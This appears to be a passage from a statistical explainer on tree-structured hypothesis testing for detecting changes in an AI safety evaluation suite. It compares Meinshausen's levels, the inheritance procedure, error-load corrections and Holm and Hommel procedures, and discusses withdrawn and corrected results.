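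Rosenbaum's result does allow testing some hypotheses side by side, each at the full α. Bartroff and Song (2013) restate the condition in *A Rejection Principle for Sequential Tests of Multiple Hypotheses* as a requirement that the first group with any true hypothesis contain only one true hypothesis. Rosenbaum's example compares chromosome damage in tuberculosis patients after drug treatment with damage in the same patients before treatment and in healthy people. The first hypothesis is that damage after treatment is no higher than the average of the other two levels. If that is false, damage after treatment must be higher than at least one of them. So "no higher than before treatment" and "no higher than in healthy people" can't both be true, and Rosenbaum can test each at the full α.

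The domains of a safety suite do not meet this condition, because three of the four may be unchanged when the root's null is false.

### Why the descent is not closed testing

The descent also looks like closed testing, in which the evaluator rejects a hypothesis only after rejecting every combined hypothesis that includes it. Bowers and colleagues place their method in that tradition, but a tree contains only a few of the combined hypotheses. The example tree has no node for "Nothing changed in fraud or cyber", so the evaluator never tests that hypothesis.

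With two slices, the methods are the same, because the root and the two leaves are the only combined hypotheses. With three slices under one root, the tree leaves out the three pairs of slices. The tree for the 16-slice suite has 21 nodes, out of 65,535 possible combined hypotheses.

Testing the missing hypotheses would have prevented the error in the cyber domain. Even among hypotheses about whole domains, eight include cyber, and the descent tests only two of them, the one for cyber alone and the one for the whole suite. Closed testing would also require the evaluator to reject "nothing changed in cyber, self-harm or privacy". The pooled z-score of those 12 slices is zero, so the test is far from rejecting it. This hypothesis covers exactly the slices that did not change, and the proof that closed testing has strong control depends on testing it.

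Bartroff and Song show how closed testing meets Rosenbaum's condition. If two hypotheses in the same group are true, the hypothesis that combines them is also true. Closed testing includes that combined hypothesis in an earlier group, so the group with the two true hypotheses can't be the first to contain a true one. A tree may have no node that combines just the cyber and self-harm nulls, even when both are true.

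A procedure can have strong control without the missing hypotheses. *The sequential rejection principle of familywise error control* (Goeman and Solari, 2010) gives conditions that apply to chains, trees and closed testing. Suppose the evaluator has rejected every false null hypothesis and no true one. If the probability of a false rejection at the next step is at most α, and rejecting more hypotheses never makes the remaining ones harder to reject, the whole procedure has strong control.

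In a chain, only one true hypothesis can be tested at that point. In the running example, the evaluator would have rejected the root, the fraud domain and its four families, and would be testing cyber, self-harm and privacy at 0.05 each. The chance of a false rejection at this step is 14%. To lower it to 5% with the same tree, the evaluator has to test the domains at stricter levels.

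## Which significance levels keep a tree's false discoveries in check?

Meinshausen (2008), in *Hierarchical testing of variable importance*, gives each node a share of α that depends on its size. If a tree has L leaves and a node has k of them below it, the evaluator tests the node at level

α × k/L,

and only after rejecting every node above it. In the 16-slice suite with α = 0.05, the root keeps the full 0.05. Each domain contains four of the 16 slices, so its level is 0.0125, and the level for a single family is 0.0031.

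Meinshausen's method tests which of many predictor variables influence an outcome. When several predictors rise and fall together, an analyst often can't tell which of them matters but can show that at least one does. The method therefore reports the smallest groups that still show an effect. According to Meinshausen, it is about as powerful as Holm's procedure for single variables and much more powerful for groups.

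The level for a single slice, α/L, is the same as Bonferroni's threshold, but to name a slice the evaluator must also have rejected its domain and the whole suite. These levels are therefore no better than Bonferroni's for naming single slices. Their benefit is that the evaluator can also make claims about domains, at four times the slice level, while keeping the probability of any false claim at 5%.

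### Dividing a parent's level among its children

Ehm and colleagues prove strong control under a more general rule, which requires the levels of a node's children to add up to no more than the node's own level. Meinshausen's levels satisfy this rule because a node's leaves are divided among its children. An evaluator who cares most about fraud could instead give fraud 0.02 and the other three domains 0.01 each, as long as they choose these levels before seeing the results.

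If nothing changed, the root test alone keeps the FWER at or below α. If something did change, any false rejection comes with the false rejection of an exposed null, as the previous section showed. By Boole's inequality, the FWER is then at most the sum of the exposed nulls' levels. Ehm and colleagues show by induction that if all of a node's ancestors contain a change, the levels of the exposed nulls in its branch (the node and everything below it) add up to at most the node's own level. Applied to the root, this means the sum over the whole tree is at most α.

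1. If the node is a leaf, the only possible exposed null in the branch is the leaf itself, so the claim holds.
2. If the node is higher up and nothing changed below it, the node is the only exposed null in its branch, and the claim holds again.
3. If something did change below it, all the exposed nulls lie in its children's branches. Assuming the claim holds for those smaller branches, the exposed nulls' levels add up to at most the sum of the children's levels. By the rule, that is at most the node's level.

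Working up from the leaves, the claim eventually covers the root, whose level is α.

The proof requires only that each test be valid on its own. The probability that the evaluator reaches an exposed null and rejects it can't exceed the probability that the null's p-value is at or below the test's level. For a valid test, that probability is at most the level, no matter how the tests depend on each other or how much power the tests above it have. This matters because tests on the same path share data. For example, the pooled z-score for fraud includes the z-scores of all its families.

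Bowers and colleagues also give bounds that take power into account, but these need the stronger condition that a true null's p-value remains valid even when one looks only at the evaluations that reached it. In their August 2026 correction, they call it an open question whether their own tests meet this condition.

No choice of levels can fix an invalid node test. The pooled z-score, for example, gives p-values that are too small if the slices tend to rise and fall together.

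The rule also works for hypotheses other than node nulls. For example, an evaluator could test "the domain's average score did not change", which can be true even when the domain's node null is false. The proof still holds because it uses only the first true hypothesis on each path.

Ehm and colleagues note that the rule covers several separate trees if the levels of their roots add up to at most α. An evaluator could therefore skip the test of the whole suite and start with the four domains at 0.0125 each, the same level as before. Testing the suite first lets the evaluator report a change somewhere even if no domain reaches 0.0125, but it can also end the search too early. If self-harm changed by the same amount as fraud in the opposite direction, the two changes would cancel and the evaluator would stop at the root. Starting with the domains would detect both changes.

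Another variant uses Holm's procedure among the children of each node. This loosens the thresholds after the first rejection, but the evaluator may continue downwards only if Holm's procedure rejects all the children. In the running example, the evaluator would reject fraud but fail to reject cyber, and so would not test any families. Ehm and colleagues show that neither version is better in every case.

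### A higher level for the leaves

The evaluator can test the leaves at a higher level because a changed domain must contain at least one changed family, so at most three of its four families can be exposed nulls. Ehm and colleagues prove that the evaluator may divide the parent's level by the number of children minus one when those children are leaves. Each family's level then rises from 0.0125/4 = 0.0031 to 0.0125/3 = 0.0042. If a node has just two leaves, the evaluator can test each one at the parent's full level. Meinshausen had already used this improvement, which goes back to work by Shaffer in 1986.

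The same argument doesn't work for the four domains. If the evaluator tested them at 0.05/3 = 0.0167 each and only fraud had changed, the tests of the three unchanged domains would use the whole 0.05. That would leave nothing for testing the families within fraud, some of which may also be unchanged. A leaf has nothing below it to test, so its share of the level is available for other tests once it is known to have changed.

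The next table gives upper limits on the FWER for the 16-slice suite. The limits for the two corrected versions hold however the tests depend on each other. The uncorrected figures are from the previous section and assume independent tests that never miss a real change.

| Slices that changed | Every test at 0.05 | Families at 0.0031 | Families at 0.0042 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5% | 5% |
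| All four fraud families | 14% | 3.75% | 3.75% |
| One fraud family | 26% | 4.7% | 5% |
| One family in each domain | 46% | 3.75% | 5% |
| All 16 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Ehm and colleagues also show that little further improvement is possible if the evaluator is almost certain to reject every changed node above the leaves. For this suite, their argument involves two patterns of change. Let d be the significance level for each domain and f the significance level for each family.

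- If one family changed in each domain, the evaluator tests 12 unchanged families. With independent tests and small levels, the FWER is about 12f, so f can be at most about 0.0042.
- If only one fraud family changed, the evaluator tests three unchanged domains and three unchanged families. The FWER is about 3d + 3f. With f at 0.0042, d can be at most about 0.0125.

These are the levels already in use, and they give an exact FWER of 4.9% for independent tests under either pattern. The evaluator could test the domains at a higher level only by testing the families at a lower one. Raising both levels would keep the FWER in check only if the evaluator had some chance of missing a changed domain and so never testing the unchanged families inside it.

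### Passing on the level of a finished branch

When all four fraud families changed, the limit in the table is only 3.75%, because fraud's share of 0.0125 can't produce a false alarm. Holm's procedure uses the same kind of slack to improve on Bonferroni's. Goeman and Solari show how to use it in a tree with their *sequential rejection principle*.

The principle described in the previous section has two conditions. The first limits the probability of a false rejection to α when the evaluator has rejected every false null hypothesis and no true one. Goeman and Solari call this the critical case. The second, monotonicity, requires that rejecting more hypotheses never lowers the significance level of any that remain.

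To see why these conditions give strong control, suppose the p-values would produce no false rejection in the next round of the critical case. This happens with probability at least 1 − α. The real evaluation starts with no rejections, and as long as it has made no error, every hypothesis it has rejected is also rejected in the critical case. By monotonicity, its levels for the true nulls are therefore no higher than in the critical case, so the same p-values can't produce a first false rejection. The evaluation therefore makes no false rejections.

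In a tree, the exposed nulls are the only nodes left to test in the critical case, and together they cover each unchanged slice exactly once. Their levels under Meinshausen's method therefore add up to α times the share of slices that did not change. Goeman and Solari use this to divide by the number of slices the evaluator has not yet rejected instead of the total number. After rejecting all four fraud families, the evaluator has 12 slices left and can test each remaining domain at 0.05 × 4/12 = 0.0167 instead of 0.0125.

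Goeman and Finos (2012), in *The Inheritance Procedure*, developed a version that passes a rejected node's level to its closest relatives:

1. Give the root the whole level α and all other nodes a level of 0.
2. Reject each node whose p-value is at or below its current level.
3. Divide the level of each newly rejected node among its children in proportion to the number of leaves below them. Leave out any child whose entire branch the evaluator has rejected. If no child remains, return the level to the parent and divide it there in the same way.
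4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are no new rejections.

Kuerban (2013), in *A Tutorial on the Inheritance Procedure for Multiple Testing of Tree-structured Hypotheses*, works through a tree with three leaves, which could stand for a small suite like this one:

```
           suite
          /     \
      cyber     fraud
               /     \
          fraud 1   fraud 2
```

Suppose the p-values are 0.0001 for the suite, 0.0009 for fraud, 0.012 for fraud 1, 0.03 for fraud 2 and 0.04 for cyber. After each rejection, the remaining nodes have these levels:

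| Latest rejection | Cyber | Fraud | Fraud 1 | Fraud 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suite | 0.0167 | 0.0333 | 0 | 0 |
| Fraud | 0.0167 | – | 0.0167 | 0.0167 |
| Fraud 1 | 0.0167 | – | – | 0.0333 |
| Fraud 2 | 0.05 | – | – | – |

Fraud has two of the three leaves below it, so it receives two thirds of the root's level. When the evaluator rejects fraud, its two families share this level equally. The evaluator can then reject fraud 1, which has no children, so its 0.0167 goes back up to fraud and down to fraud 2. This raises the level for fraud 2 to 0.0333, so the evaluator can reject it with its p-value of 0.03. Once the whole fraud branch is rejected, its level goes up to the root and down to cyber, which the evaluator can now test at the full 0.05 and reject. The levels in each row add up to 0.05, so the total level of the remaining tests never exceeds α.

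With Meinshausen's fixed levels and no gain at the leaves, the evaluator would have rejected only one of the three slices, fraud 1. Dividing the level by the number of remaining slices would not have helped, because fraud 2 and cyber would each have been tested at 0.025. Holm's procedure also rejects only fraud 1. Hommel's rejects all three, but it relies on the Simes test's assumption about dependence.

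The inheritance procedure keeps the level close to earlier rejections, so it tends to find clusters of changed nodes, which Goeman and Finos consider easier to interpret than findings scattered over the tree. The procedure can also use the logical relations between nodes. In the small tree, the evaluator may test fraud at the full 0.05 after rejecting the suite, because if fraud did not change, cyber must have changed, and cyber has no nodes below it to share its level with. Cyber's own level stays at 0.0167, because a changed fraud branch may still contain an unchanged family.

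The inheritance procedure never rejects fewer hypotheses than Meinshausen's method. In *A Sequential Rejection Testing Method for High-Dimensional Regression with Correlated Variables*, Mandozzi and Bühlmann compare this gain to that of Holm's procedure over Bonferroni's and say that the gain over Meinshausen's method may be small for some datasets.

### Why an unrejected branch must keep its level

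Passing on the level of branches that the evaluator did not reject can lead to discoveries that the procedure does not allow. In the 16-slice suite, cyber, self-harm and privacy have a combined level of 0.0375. If the evaluator added this to fraud's 0.0125 and divided the total among the four fraud families, each would have a level of 0.0125. The evaluator could then name the family with the smallest p-value, 0.0124.

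But this would break the 5% limit. Suppose only one fraud family changed, and the evaluator is sure to reject the suite and the fraud domain. The three unchanged domains each have a 1.25% chance of causing a false alarm. If none does, the evaluator tests the three unchanged fraud families at 0.0125 each, which adds about the same risk. With independent tests, the FWER is 7.3%.

A rejected branch can pass on its significance level without raising the family-wise error rate (FWER), the probability of at least one false rejection. If all the rejections in the branch were correct, its share of the level could not have caused a false rejection. If one of them was false, the evaluation already contains a false rejection, and further ones don't raise the FWER.

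In *Efficient Multiple Testing Adjustment for Hierarchical Inference*, Renaux and Bühlmann (2021) proposed passing on the level of certain groups that the analyst could not reject. They withdrew the paper six months later because one step of the proof does not hold in general. In that step, they assumed that the probability of falsely rejecting a group is at most the group's level. This is true when the level is fixed in advance, but under their rule the level depends on the results of earlier tests.

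A rule that violates monotonicity can fail to control the FWER even if its levels never add up to more than α at any step. Goeman and Solari construct an example with two main hypotheses, each with one follow-up. With α = 0.05, the analyst could test the main hypotheses at 0.001 each. If only one is rejected, the analyst tests its follow-up at 0.049. If both are rejected, the analyst tests each follow-up at 0.025, so the extra rejection lowers the follow-up's level, which violates monotonicity. They describe dependent data in which the analyst tends to reject only the main hypothesis whose follow-up will produce a false alarm. On such data, the FWER with these levels is at least 9.8%.

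### The corrected tree on the 16-slice suite

With domains tested at 0.0125 and families at 0.0042, the descent gives these results:

| Node | p-value | Level | Test result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole suite | 0.023 | 0.05 | Rejects, correctly |
| A (fraud) | 0.000005 | 0.0125 | Rejects, correctly |
| B (cyber) | 0.032 | 0.0125 | Does not reject |
| C (self-harm) | 0.25 | 0.0125 | Does not reject |
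| D (privacy) | 0.32 | 0.0125 | Does not reject |
| Four fraud families | 0.012 to 0.046 | 0.0042 | Rejects none |

The evaluator can report that the fine-tune changed something in the fraud domain but can't name a family. The correction removes the false alarm in cyber, but it also removes the four correct findings about single families.

This is more than Holm's and Hommel's procedures found in the 16 slices, because the tree combines the evidence from the four fraud families. Holm's procedure on the four domains also identified fraud at the same threshold, but the tree lets the evaluator go on to test the families without exceeding the 5% limit.

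A disadvantage of the tree is that a node's adjusted p-value can't be smaller than that of any node above it. Mandozzi and Bühlmann (2016), in *Hierarchical Testing in the High-Dimensional Setting With Correlated Variables*, describe how to calculate adjusted p-values for Meinshausen's method. The analyst multiplies each node's p-value by L/k, then takes the largest result among that node and the nodes above it. For fraud, multiplying by 16/4 gives 0.00002, but the suite's value is 0.023, so fraud's adjusted p-value is also 0.023. An evaluator who wanted an FWER of 1% would have to stop at the root and could not report fraud, whereas Holm's procedure on the four domains would still report it.

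The inheritance procedure can't help the evaluator name a family in this suite, because it has no spare level to pass on until the evaluator rejects a slice. Renaux and Bühlmann saw the same problem in data on 46 growth traits of yeast, where Goeman and Solari's improved levels gave exactly the same results as fixed levels because the analysis found almost no significant single variables. The error in Renaux and Bühlmann's proof does not affect this comparison.

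To reject a family at the 0.0042 level, the evaluator needs a z-score of about 2.87, or 2.96 at the 0.0031 level. If the same proportions of answers changed, the strongest fraud family would reach 2.87 with about 130 prompts instead of 100, and 2.96 with about 140. The weakest fraud family would need about 205 prompts to reach 2.87.

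## Can weak tests lower in the tree replace the correction?

Meinshausen's levels guard against the worst case, in which the evaluator detects every changed domain and so tests every unchanged family inside it. Real tests often miss a change, especially lower in the tree, where each test has less data. An evaluator who misses a changed domain can't raise a false alarm about the families inside it. Bowers and colleagues proposed calculating the size of this effect before testing, and correcting the levels only as far as necessary. They argued that in some trees the evaluator could test every node at the full 5%.

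The calculation needs a planned effect. Suppose the evaluator expects the fine-tune to raise every family's z-score by 0.98 on average. Pooling four families multiplies the expected z-score by √4 = 2, and pooling 16 multiplies it by 4. If the expected z-score is s, the power of a two-sided test at the 0.05 level is

Φ(s − 1.96) + Φ(−s − 1.96),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below x. This gives a power of 97.5% for the whole suite, 50% for a domain and about 17% for a family. To keep the arithmetic simple, the examples below round the suite's power up to 1.

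### How often the evaluator reaches an unchanged node

To reject an exposed null, the evaluator must first reject every node above it. The probability of a false rejection at that node is therefore the probability of reaching it multiplied by the probability of rejecting it once reached. The probability of reaching it is the product of the powers of the tests above it, where each power is conditional on the evaluator having got that far. If the probability of then rejecting the node is no larger than its level, Boole's inequality gives

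FWER ≤ sum over the exposed nulls of (level × product of the powers above).

Suppose one family changed in each domain and the evaluator tests everything at 0.05. With independent tests that never miss a real change, the FWER is 46%. If the evaluator detects each changed domain only half the time, the FWER falls to 26%. The bound gives 12 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 30%, which is slightly higher because it counts an evaluation with two false rejections twice.

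So low power reduces false alarms, although 26% is still far above 5%. If the root test has a power of 5% or less, the FWER can't exceed 5%, because the evaluator can't reject anything without rejecting the root. But that evaluator would also miss nearly every real change.

### The error load

An evaluator doesn't know in advance which nodes are exposed nulls, so Bowers and colleagues count every node below the root as if it were one. In a tree where each node has k children, let θ₁ be the planned power at the root, θ₂ the planned power one level down, and so on. The load at depth ℓ, with the root at depth 1, is

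G_ℓ = k^(ℓ−1) × θ₁ × θ₂ × … × θ_(ℓ−1).

This is the number of nodes at that depth multiplied by the planned chance of reaching each one. The *error load* is the sum of these products from depth 2 down to the leaves, which is roughly the number of tests the evaluator can expect to run below the root.

If the planned powers are no lower than the true ones, the FWER is at most α times the error load. So if the error load is at most 1, you can test every node at the full α. Bowers and colleagues call this case *natural gating*.

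In the 16-slice suite, the domains have a load of 4 × 1 = 4 and the families have a load of 16 × 1 × 0.5 = 8. These add up to an error load of 12, so the evaluator has to correct the levels.

Few useful designs would pass this check. The domains alone contribute four times the root's power, so the load can be 1 or less only if the root's power is at most 25%. If the evaluator also counts the families and plans for the same shift in each, the limit is about 19%. An evaluator who passed the check would therefore expect to miss the planned change at the first test about four times out of five. In general, a root with k children must have a power of at most 1/k to pass, so weak tests lower in the tree aren't enough on their own.

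False alarms can be infrequent even when the load is above 1, because many of the nodes the load counts may not be exposed nulls. Bowers and colleagues simulated a tree with three levels of two-way splits and a real change in one of its eight leaves. They measured the change by Cohen's d, the difference between two group means in standard deviations.

| Effect size (d) | Load of the exposed nulls only | Error load | FWER with every test at 0.05 | FWER with adjusted levels |
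|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.74 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 0.10 | 0.87 | 2.42 | 4.1% | 3.6% |
| 0.12 | 1.23 | 3.76 | 6.0% | 3.9% |
| 0.20 | 2.41 | 9.79 | 11.7% | 4.4% |

The uncorrected FWER passes 5% when the load of the exposed nulls passes 1. By then the error load is about 3, so the rule triggers a correction earlier than necessary for this pattern of changes. The simulation drew the p-values of parents and children independently, which leaves out a complication that arises when both tests use the same data.

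### Levels that depend on planned power

When the error load is above 1, Bowers and colleagues divide α at each depth by the load at that depth, without letting any level exceed α:

level at depth ℓ = min(α, α/G_ℓ).

| Depth | Nodes | Load if domains have power 0.5 | Level | Load if no test misses | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domains | 4 | 4 | 0.0125 | 4 | 0.0125 |
| Families | 16 | 8 | 0.00625 | 16 | 0.0031 |

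If no test misses a real change, the load at each depth is the number of nodes there, and the levels are the same as Meinshausen's. Planning for 50% power at the domains doubles the level for the families.

Strong control holds because each exposed null's chance of a false rejection is at most α times its share of the slices, as with Meinshausen's levels. An unchanged family inside a changed domain is tested at level α/16 divided by the planned chance of reaching it. The true chance of reaching it is no higher than planned, so the family's chance of a false rejection is at most α/16. In the same way, an unchanged domain contributes at most α/4, and the total over all exposed nulls is at most α.

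These levels have some extra margin. The planned 50% power is for a domain test at 0.05, but the evaluator tests the domains at 0.0125, where the same expected z-score gives about 30% power.

In the running example, the evaluator can again report the fraud domain but no family, because the smallest family p-value, 0.0124, is above the level of 0.00625. Combining planned power with the higher leaf level that Ehm and colleagues proved valid would raise each family's level to 0.0083, which is still too low. Even then, the evaluator could name the strongest fraud family only if they had planned for a domain power of 34% or less before seeing any results.

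Bowers and colleagues say that testing each node at α divided by the number of nodes at its depth is the best possible choice when nothing is known about power. Ehm and colleagues' higher leaf level contradicts this.

The proof also needs a regular tree, where every node has the same number of children. Bowers and colleagues give a small irregular tree where the levels fail. The root has a power of 0.9 and two children. One child changed, has a power of 0.8 and has three leaves below it, two of them unchanged. The other child is unchanged, has a planned rejection probability of 0.05 and has one leaf. The loads are 1.8 and 2.205, so the levels are 0.0278 and 0.0227. The evaluator reaches the unchanged child 90% of the time and each of the two unchanged leaves 72% of the time. The bound on the FWER is

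0.9 × 0.0278 + 2 × 0.72 × 0.0227 ≈ 0.058.

The FWER was 5.5% in 100,000 simulations. The levels are too high because the small branch has little planned power and adds almost nothing to the leaves' load, while all the exposed leaves are in the branch that the evaluator reaches often.

For irregular trees, the evaluator therefore fixes each depth's share of α in advance, with shares that add up to at most 1, and divides that share of α by the load. Each depth can then contribute no more than its share to the FWER, even if every node there is an exposed null. Equal shares reduced the FWER in this example to 2.7%, but they also lower the significance levels for individual tests. In a suite the size of the running example, they would halve these levels to 0.00625 for domains and 0.0031 for families.

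### The miscomputed loads

Until the August 2026 correction, Bowers and colleagues' main practical claim was that real trials usually need no adjustment. They calculated error loads for 25 randomised trials in American higher education and reported values between 0.025 and 0.051, far below 1. They concluded that testing every node at the full 5% gave strong control in all 25.

Under their own definition, no tree with two or more branches at the root can have a load that low. A two-sided test at the 0.05 level rejects at least 5% of the time under the power formula, so two children already give a load of 0.1. The correction lists four errors in the calculation:

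- The code multiplied the chance of reaching each node by the node's own probability of rejection, and started at the root instead of one level below it.
- It used statistical weights as the sizes of the nodes, where it should have used the number of participants.
- It counted only one tail of a two-sided test.
- It included only the part of the tree that an earlier run had reached, when the load should cover the whole planned tree.

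The wrong node sizes made the load far too small in an example from manytestsr, the R package that implements the method. The example dataset has 1,268 people, but the calculation took the size of the root to be 0.225. At that size, every test seems to have almost no power, and its one-tailed probability of rejection is close to 2.5% whatever the effect. The load came out as 0.028 for a small effect (d = 0.10) and 0.041 for a very large one (d = 0.80). With the correct number of people, the root test would detect the very large effect almost every time, and since the root has two children, the load would be at least 2.

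Including each node's own power in the product was a smaller error, but it affected even calculations that used the right sample sizes. In a regular tree, this error divides the load by the number of children per node. For a tree with 500 participants and three children per node, the manytestsr documentation showed a load of 14.9, but the load as defined is about 45.

The corrected loads range from 1.12 to 40.9 at the planning effect size of d = 0.20. They exceed 1 in all 25 trials, so the rule doesn't support testing at the full 5% in any of them. Individual findings from those trials may still be right, but the promised limit on false rejections no longer applies to them. From version 0.0.4.1008, the package's load function stops with an error if a user enters weights as node sizes. An earlier page for manytestsr included a warning that the statistical properties of some of the package's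 procedures had not been proven.

Bowers and colleagues also simulated a design that they knew to have a high load. It was modelled on the National Job Corps Study, a trial of a federal training programme, with 99 centres in nine regions and real effects scattered among them. They first reported a load of 5.5, but the corrected figure is 38.2. With every test at the 0.05 level, the FWER was 36.2%. Setting the levels from planned power reduced it to 0.7%, which suggests that this way of correcting the tests can be much stricter than necessary.

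### Recomputing levels after branches drop out

Raising the levels as testing goes on could recover power. If the evaluator rejects only the fraud domain, they will never test the 12 families in the other domains, so it seems wasteful to keep counting them in the load. manytestsr has a function that recomputes the load on the surviving branches after each depth and gives them higher levels. Bowers and colleagues had a theorem stating that this controls the FWER if each depth's share of α depends only on earlier results.

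The theorem is false and was withdrawn in August 2026. A counterexample meets all its conditions but has an FWER of 0.063 at α = 0.05. The calculation is exact, so simulation error can't explain the excess. A result that let the evaluator return to the full 5% once few enough branches were left was also withdrawn, because it depended on the same theorem.

The 16-slice suite illustrates the problem. Suppose one family changed in each domain, the suite's test always rejects, and the tests are independent. The evaluator reserves 10% of α for the domains and 90% for the families, so the level for each of the four domains is 0.1 × 0.05/4 = 0.00125. Suppose also that the evaluator detects each changed domain half the time at this level, as planned.

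If the evaluator rejects only fraud, the surviving load is 4 × 0.5 = 2, and each fraud family has a level of 0.9 × 0.05/2 = 0.0225. Three of those families are unchanged, so the chance of a false alarm is 6.6%. If the evaluator rejects more domains, the level falls but the number of unchanged families rises, and the chance stays at about 6.6%. The evaluator rejects at least one domain in 94% of evaluations, so the FWER is 6.2%. Without recomputing, each family would keep a level of 0.0056 and the FWER would be about 3.3%.

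The recomputed levels are higher because the plan allows for the chance that the evaluator never reaches the families. But the evaluator uses these levels only after reaching some of the families, when that allowance no longer applies. The first step of Renaux and Bühlmann's withdrawn proof makes a similar mistake. It treats the results so far as known but still multiplies by the probability of reaching each node.

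An early sign of the problem appeared in the Job Corps simulation, where the method with recomputed levels had an FWER of 5.8%. Bowers and colleagues first described this as near the nominal level but now attribute it to the failure of the theorem. The same method had an FWER of only 3.3% in another of their simulations, so whether the problem appears depends on the pattern of changes. The August version contains no valid way to recompute levels, and Bowers and colleagues leave a repaired method to a later revision.

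A computer check of the mathematics did not prevent the error. Bowers and colleagues had used Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs, to check the algebra of their FWER theorems and the argument that only exposed nulls matter. The check assumed the stopping rule and valid tests, and confirmed that the bounds follow from adding up the nodes' contributions. It did not cover the probability theory behind those assumptions. The error is in a step involving a conditional probability, and the algebra after that step is sound.

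Weak control is unaffected. The fixed levels for regular and irregular trees also stand, but they need one more assumption about the tests.

### Data that parent and child share

The fixed levels require *conditional validity*, which means that a test of a true null must reject with probability at most its level even among the evaluations that reached it. An ordinary valid test may not meet this condition, because the parent's test also uses the child's data.

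Suppose a domain contains a small real change that its test usually misses. When the test does reject, chance variation in an unchanged family may have contributed. Unchanged families with unusual results are then overrepresented among those the evaluator tests next, so a test of an unchanged family at the 5% level raises a false alarm more than 5% of the time.

Bowers and colleagues estimate the size of this effect with a normal approximation. The correlation between the parent's and the child's test statistics is the square root of the child's share of the parent's data, or 0.5 for one of four equal families. When the parent's power is close to α, they find that the child's false-positive rate is about 5.0 times its level with two children per node, 3.9 times with three and 3.4 times with four. But their formula describes a parent whose result is exactly at the threshold. Under the same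 approximation, averaging over all results beyond the threshold raises the figure for four children from 3.4 to about 4.9.

The inflation falls as the parent's power rises and, for two-sided tests of pooled z-scores, disappears at about 50% power. If the real change in a domain is an improvement, an unchanged family that looks better by chance makes the domain easier to reject, while one that looks worse makes it harder. These effects cancel at 50% power. But a tree can pass the no-correction check only if its root's power is at most 1/k, which is never more than 50%. The rule for skipping the correction therefore applies only where conditional validity is in doubt.

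Bowers and colleagues argue that the inflated error rate seldom matters, because an evaluator seldom gets past a parent with low power. They also argue that the correlation is weak if each child has only a small share of its parent's data. With 25 equal families in a domain, it would be 0.2. These arguments suggest that a large effect on the FWER is less likely, but they don't prove conditional validity, which remains an open question.

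An evaluator can allow for the problem by dividing every significance level by a safety factor that covers both the inflation and any underestimate of power. For example, if sharing data doubles a false-positive rate, and two tests on the way down each have a power of 0.9 when the evaluator planned for 0.6, the factor is 2 × (0.9/0.6)² = 4.5. Bowers and colleagues no longer stand by their earlier claim that their 25 trials could tolerate a factor of 19.6, a figure that came from the miscomputed loads.

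The evaluator in the running example could easily underestimate power. The plan assumed an expected pooled z-score of 1.96 in a changed domain, but the fraud domain's z-score was 4.55. If 4.55 were the expected value, the domain test would have a power of about 98% even at the 0.0125 level. If an intervention changed one family in each domain this detectably, the evaluator would test nearly all 12 unchanged families at 0.00625 each, and the FWER could be as high as 7.5%. The manytestsr documentation accordingly treats a larger planned effect as the more conservative choice. The most conservative choice is to plan for a power of 1 at every node. The evaluator then needs neither a power estimate nor conditional validity, but the levels are the same as Meinshausen's again.

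## Does the tree find more than Holm or Hommel?

With significance levels strict enough for strong control, the tree often finds changed groups that Hommel's procedure misses. It has no clear advantage in identifying single slices and frequently identifies fewer.

A fair comparison also counts the groups implied by Hommel's rejections. An evaluator who rejects a slice's null hypothesis can also report every group that contains the slice, without adding any risk of a false positive. The tree therefore adds something only when a group changed but none of its slices is significant after a flat correction.

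### A simulated trial with 44 slices

The most detailed comparison is the Detroit Promise simulation, which uses 44 blocks of 50 students instead of slices. All nine blocks at one of the five colleges had an effect of d = 0.30. Bowers and colleagues reassigned the treatment at random 10,000 times.

| Method | Changed blocks found (of 9) | Changed college found | FWER, blocks only | FWER, all nodes |
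|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, every test at 0.05 | 0.80 | 37.4% | 3.8% | 7.7% |
| Tree, levels from planned power | 0.22 | 35.5% | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| Tree, planned power and a fixed share of α per depth | 0.086 | – | 0.1% | – |
| Inheritance procedure | 0.04 | – | 0.0% | 1.9% |
| Hommel | 0.088 | 8.5% | 2.4% | 2.4% |

A dash marks a figure that Bowers and colleagues did not report. In the last row, Hommel's procedure counts as having found the college whenever it found at least one of the nine changed blocks.

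The unadjusted tree found nine times as many changed blocks as Hommel's procedure, but it doesn't have strong control. Its error rate for blocks stayed below 5% only because the changes filled a whole college and left no unchanged cohort or block exposed.

The tree with levels from planned power found 0.22 changed blocks on average, still more than twice as many as Hommel's procedure. But because this tree is irregular, those levels are safe only under an assumption about where the changes lie, such as that they are all in one college. The version with a fixed share of α per depth needs no such assumption, but it did no better than Hommel's procedure. According to the August 2026 correction, the levels in both adjusted versions were also too lenient because the calculation behind them covered only part of the tree, so correct levels can only lower these counts.

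When the correction changed from 0.05 everywhere to levels based on planned power, the tree lost about three quarters of its block detections but found the college almost as often as before. The college test pools 450 students and comes early in the descent, where the levels are still fairly high. A block has only 50 students, and the evaluator must reject the null hypotheses for the whole trial, the college and the cohort before testing it.

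The inheritance procedure found the fewest blocks. It tests each block at about 0.05/44 = 0.0011 until it has rejected some and can pass on their levels.

### Concentrated and scattered changes

Bowers and colleagues also compared the methods in three scenarios with regular trees, where all the changed leaves are under one child of the root. Scenarios A and B use a binary tree with 256 leaves, half of them changed. A has 10 observations per leaf and an effect of d = 0.20 in each changed leaf, while B has 100 observations per leaf and d = 0.30. Scenario C uses a tree with 64 leaves and four children per node, with 16 changed leaves, 100 observations per leaf and d = 0.40. The next table gives the average number of correct findings per simulation, over 10,000 simulations. "Groups" are all nodes above the leaves, and the "adjusted tree" uses significance levels calculated from planned power.

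| Scenario | Groups, adjusted tree | Groups, inheritance | Leaves, adjusted tree | Leaves, inheritance | Leaves, Hommel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.9 | 3.7 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| B | 62.6 | 62.3 | 1.02 | 0.77 | 5.15 |
| C | 5.8 | 5.8 | 3.19 | 3.32 | 3.35 |

In scenario A, hardly any leaf is detectable on its own, and Hommel's procedure found a changed leaf in fewer than 3% of simulations. The adjusted tree still rejected almost four changed groups on average. In scenario B, which has more data per leaf, Hommel's procedure found five times as many changed leaves as the adjusted tree. In scenario C, the three methods performed almost equally.

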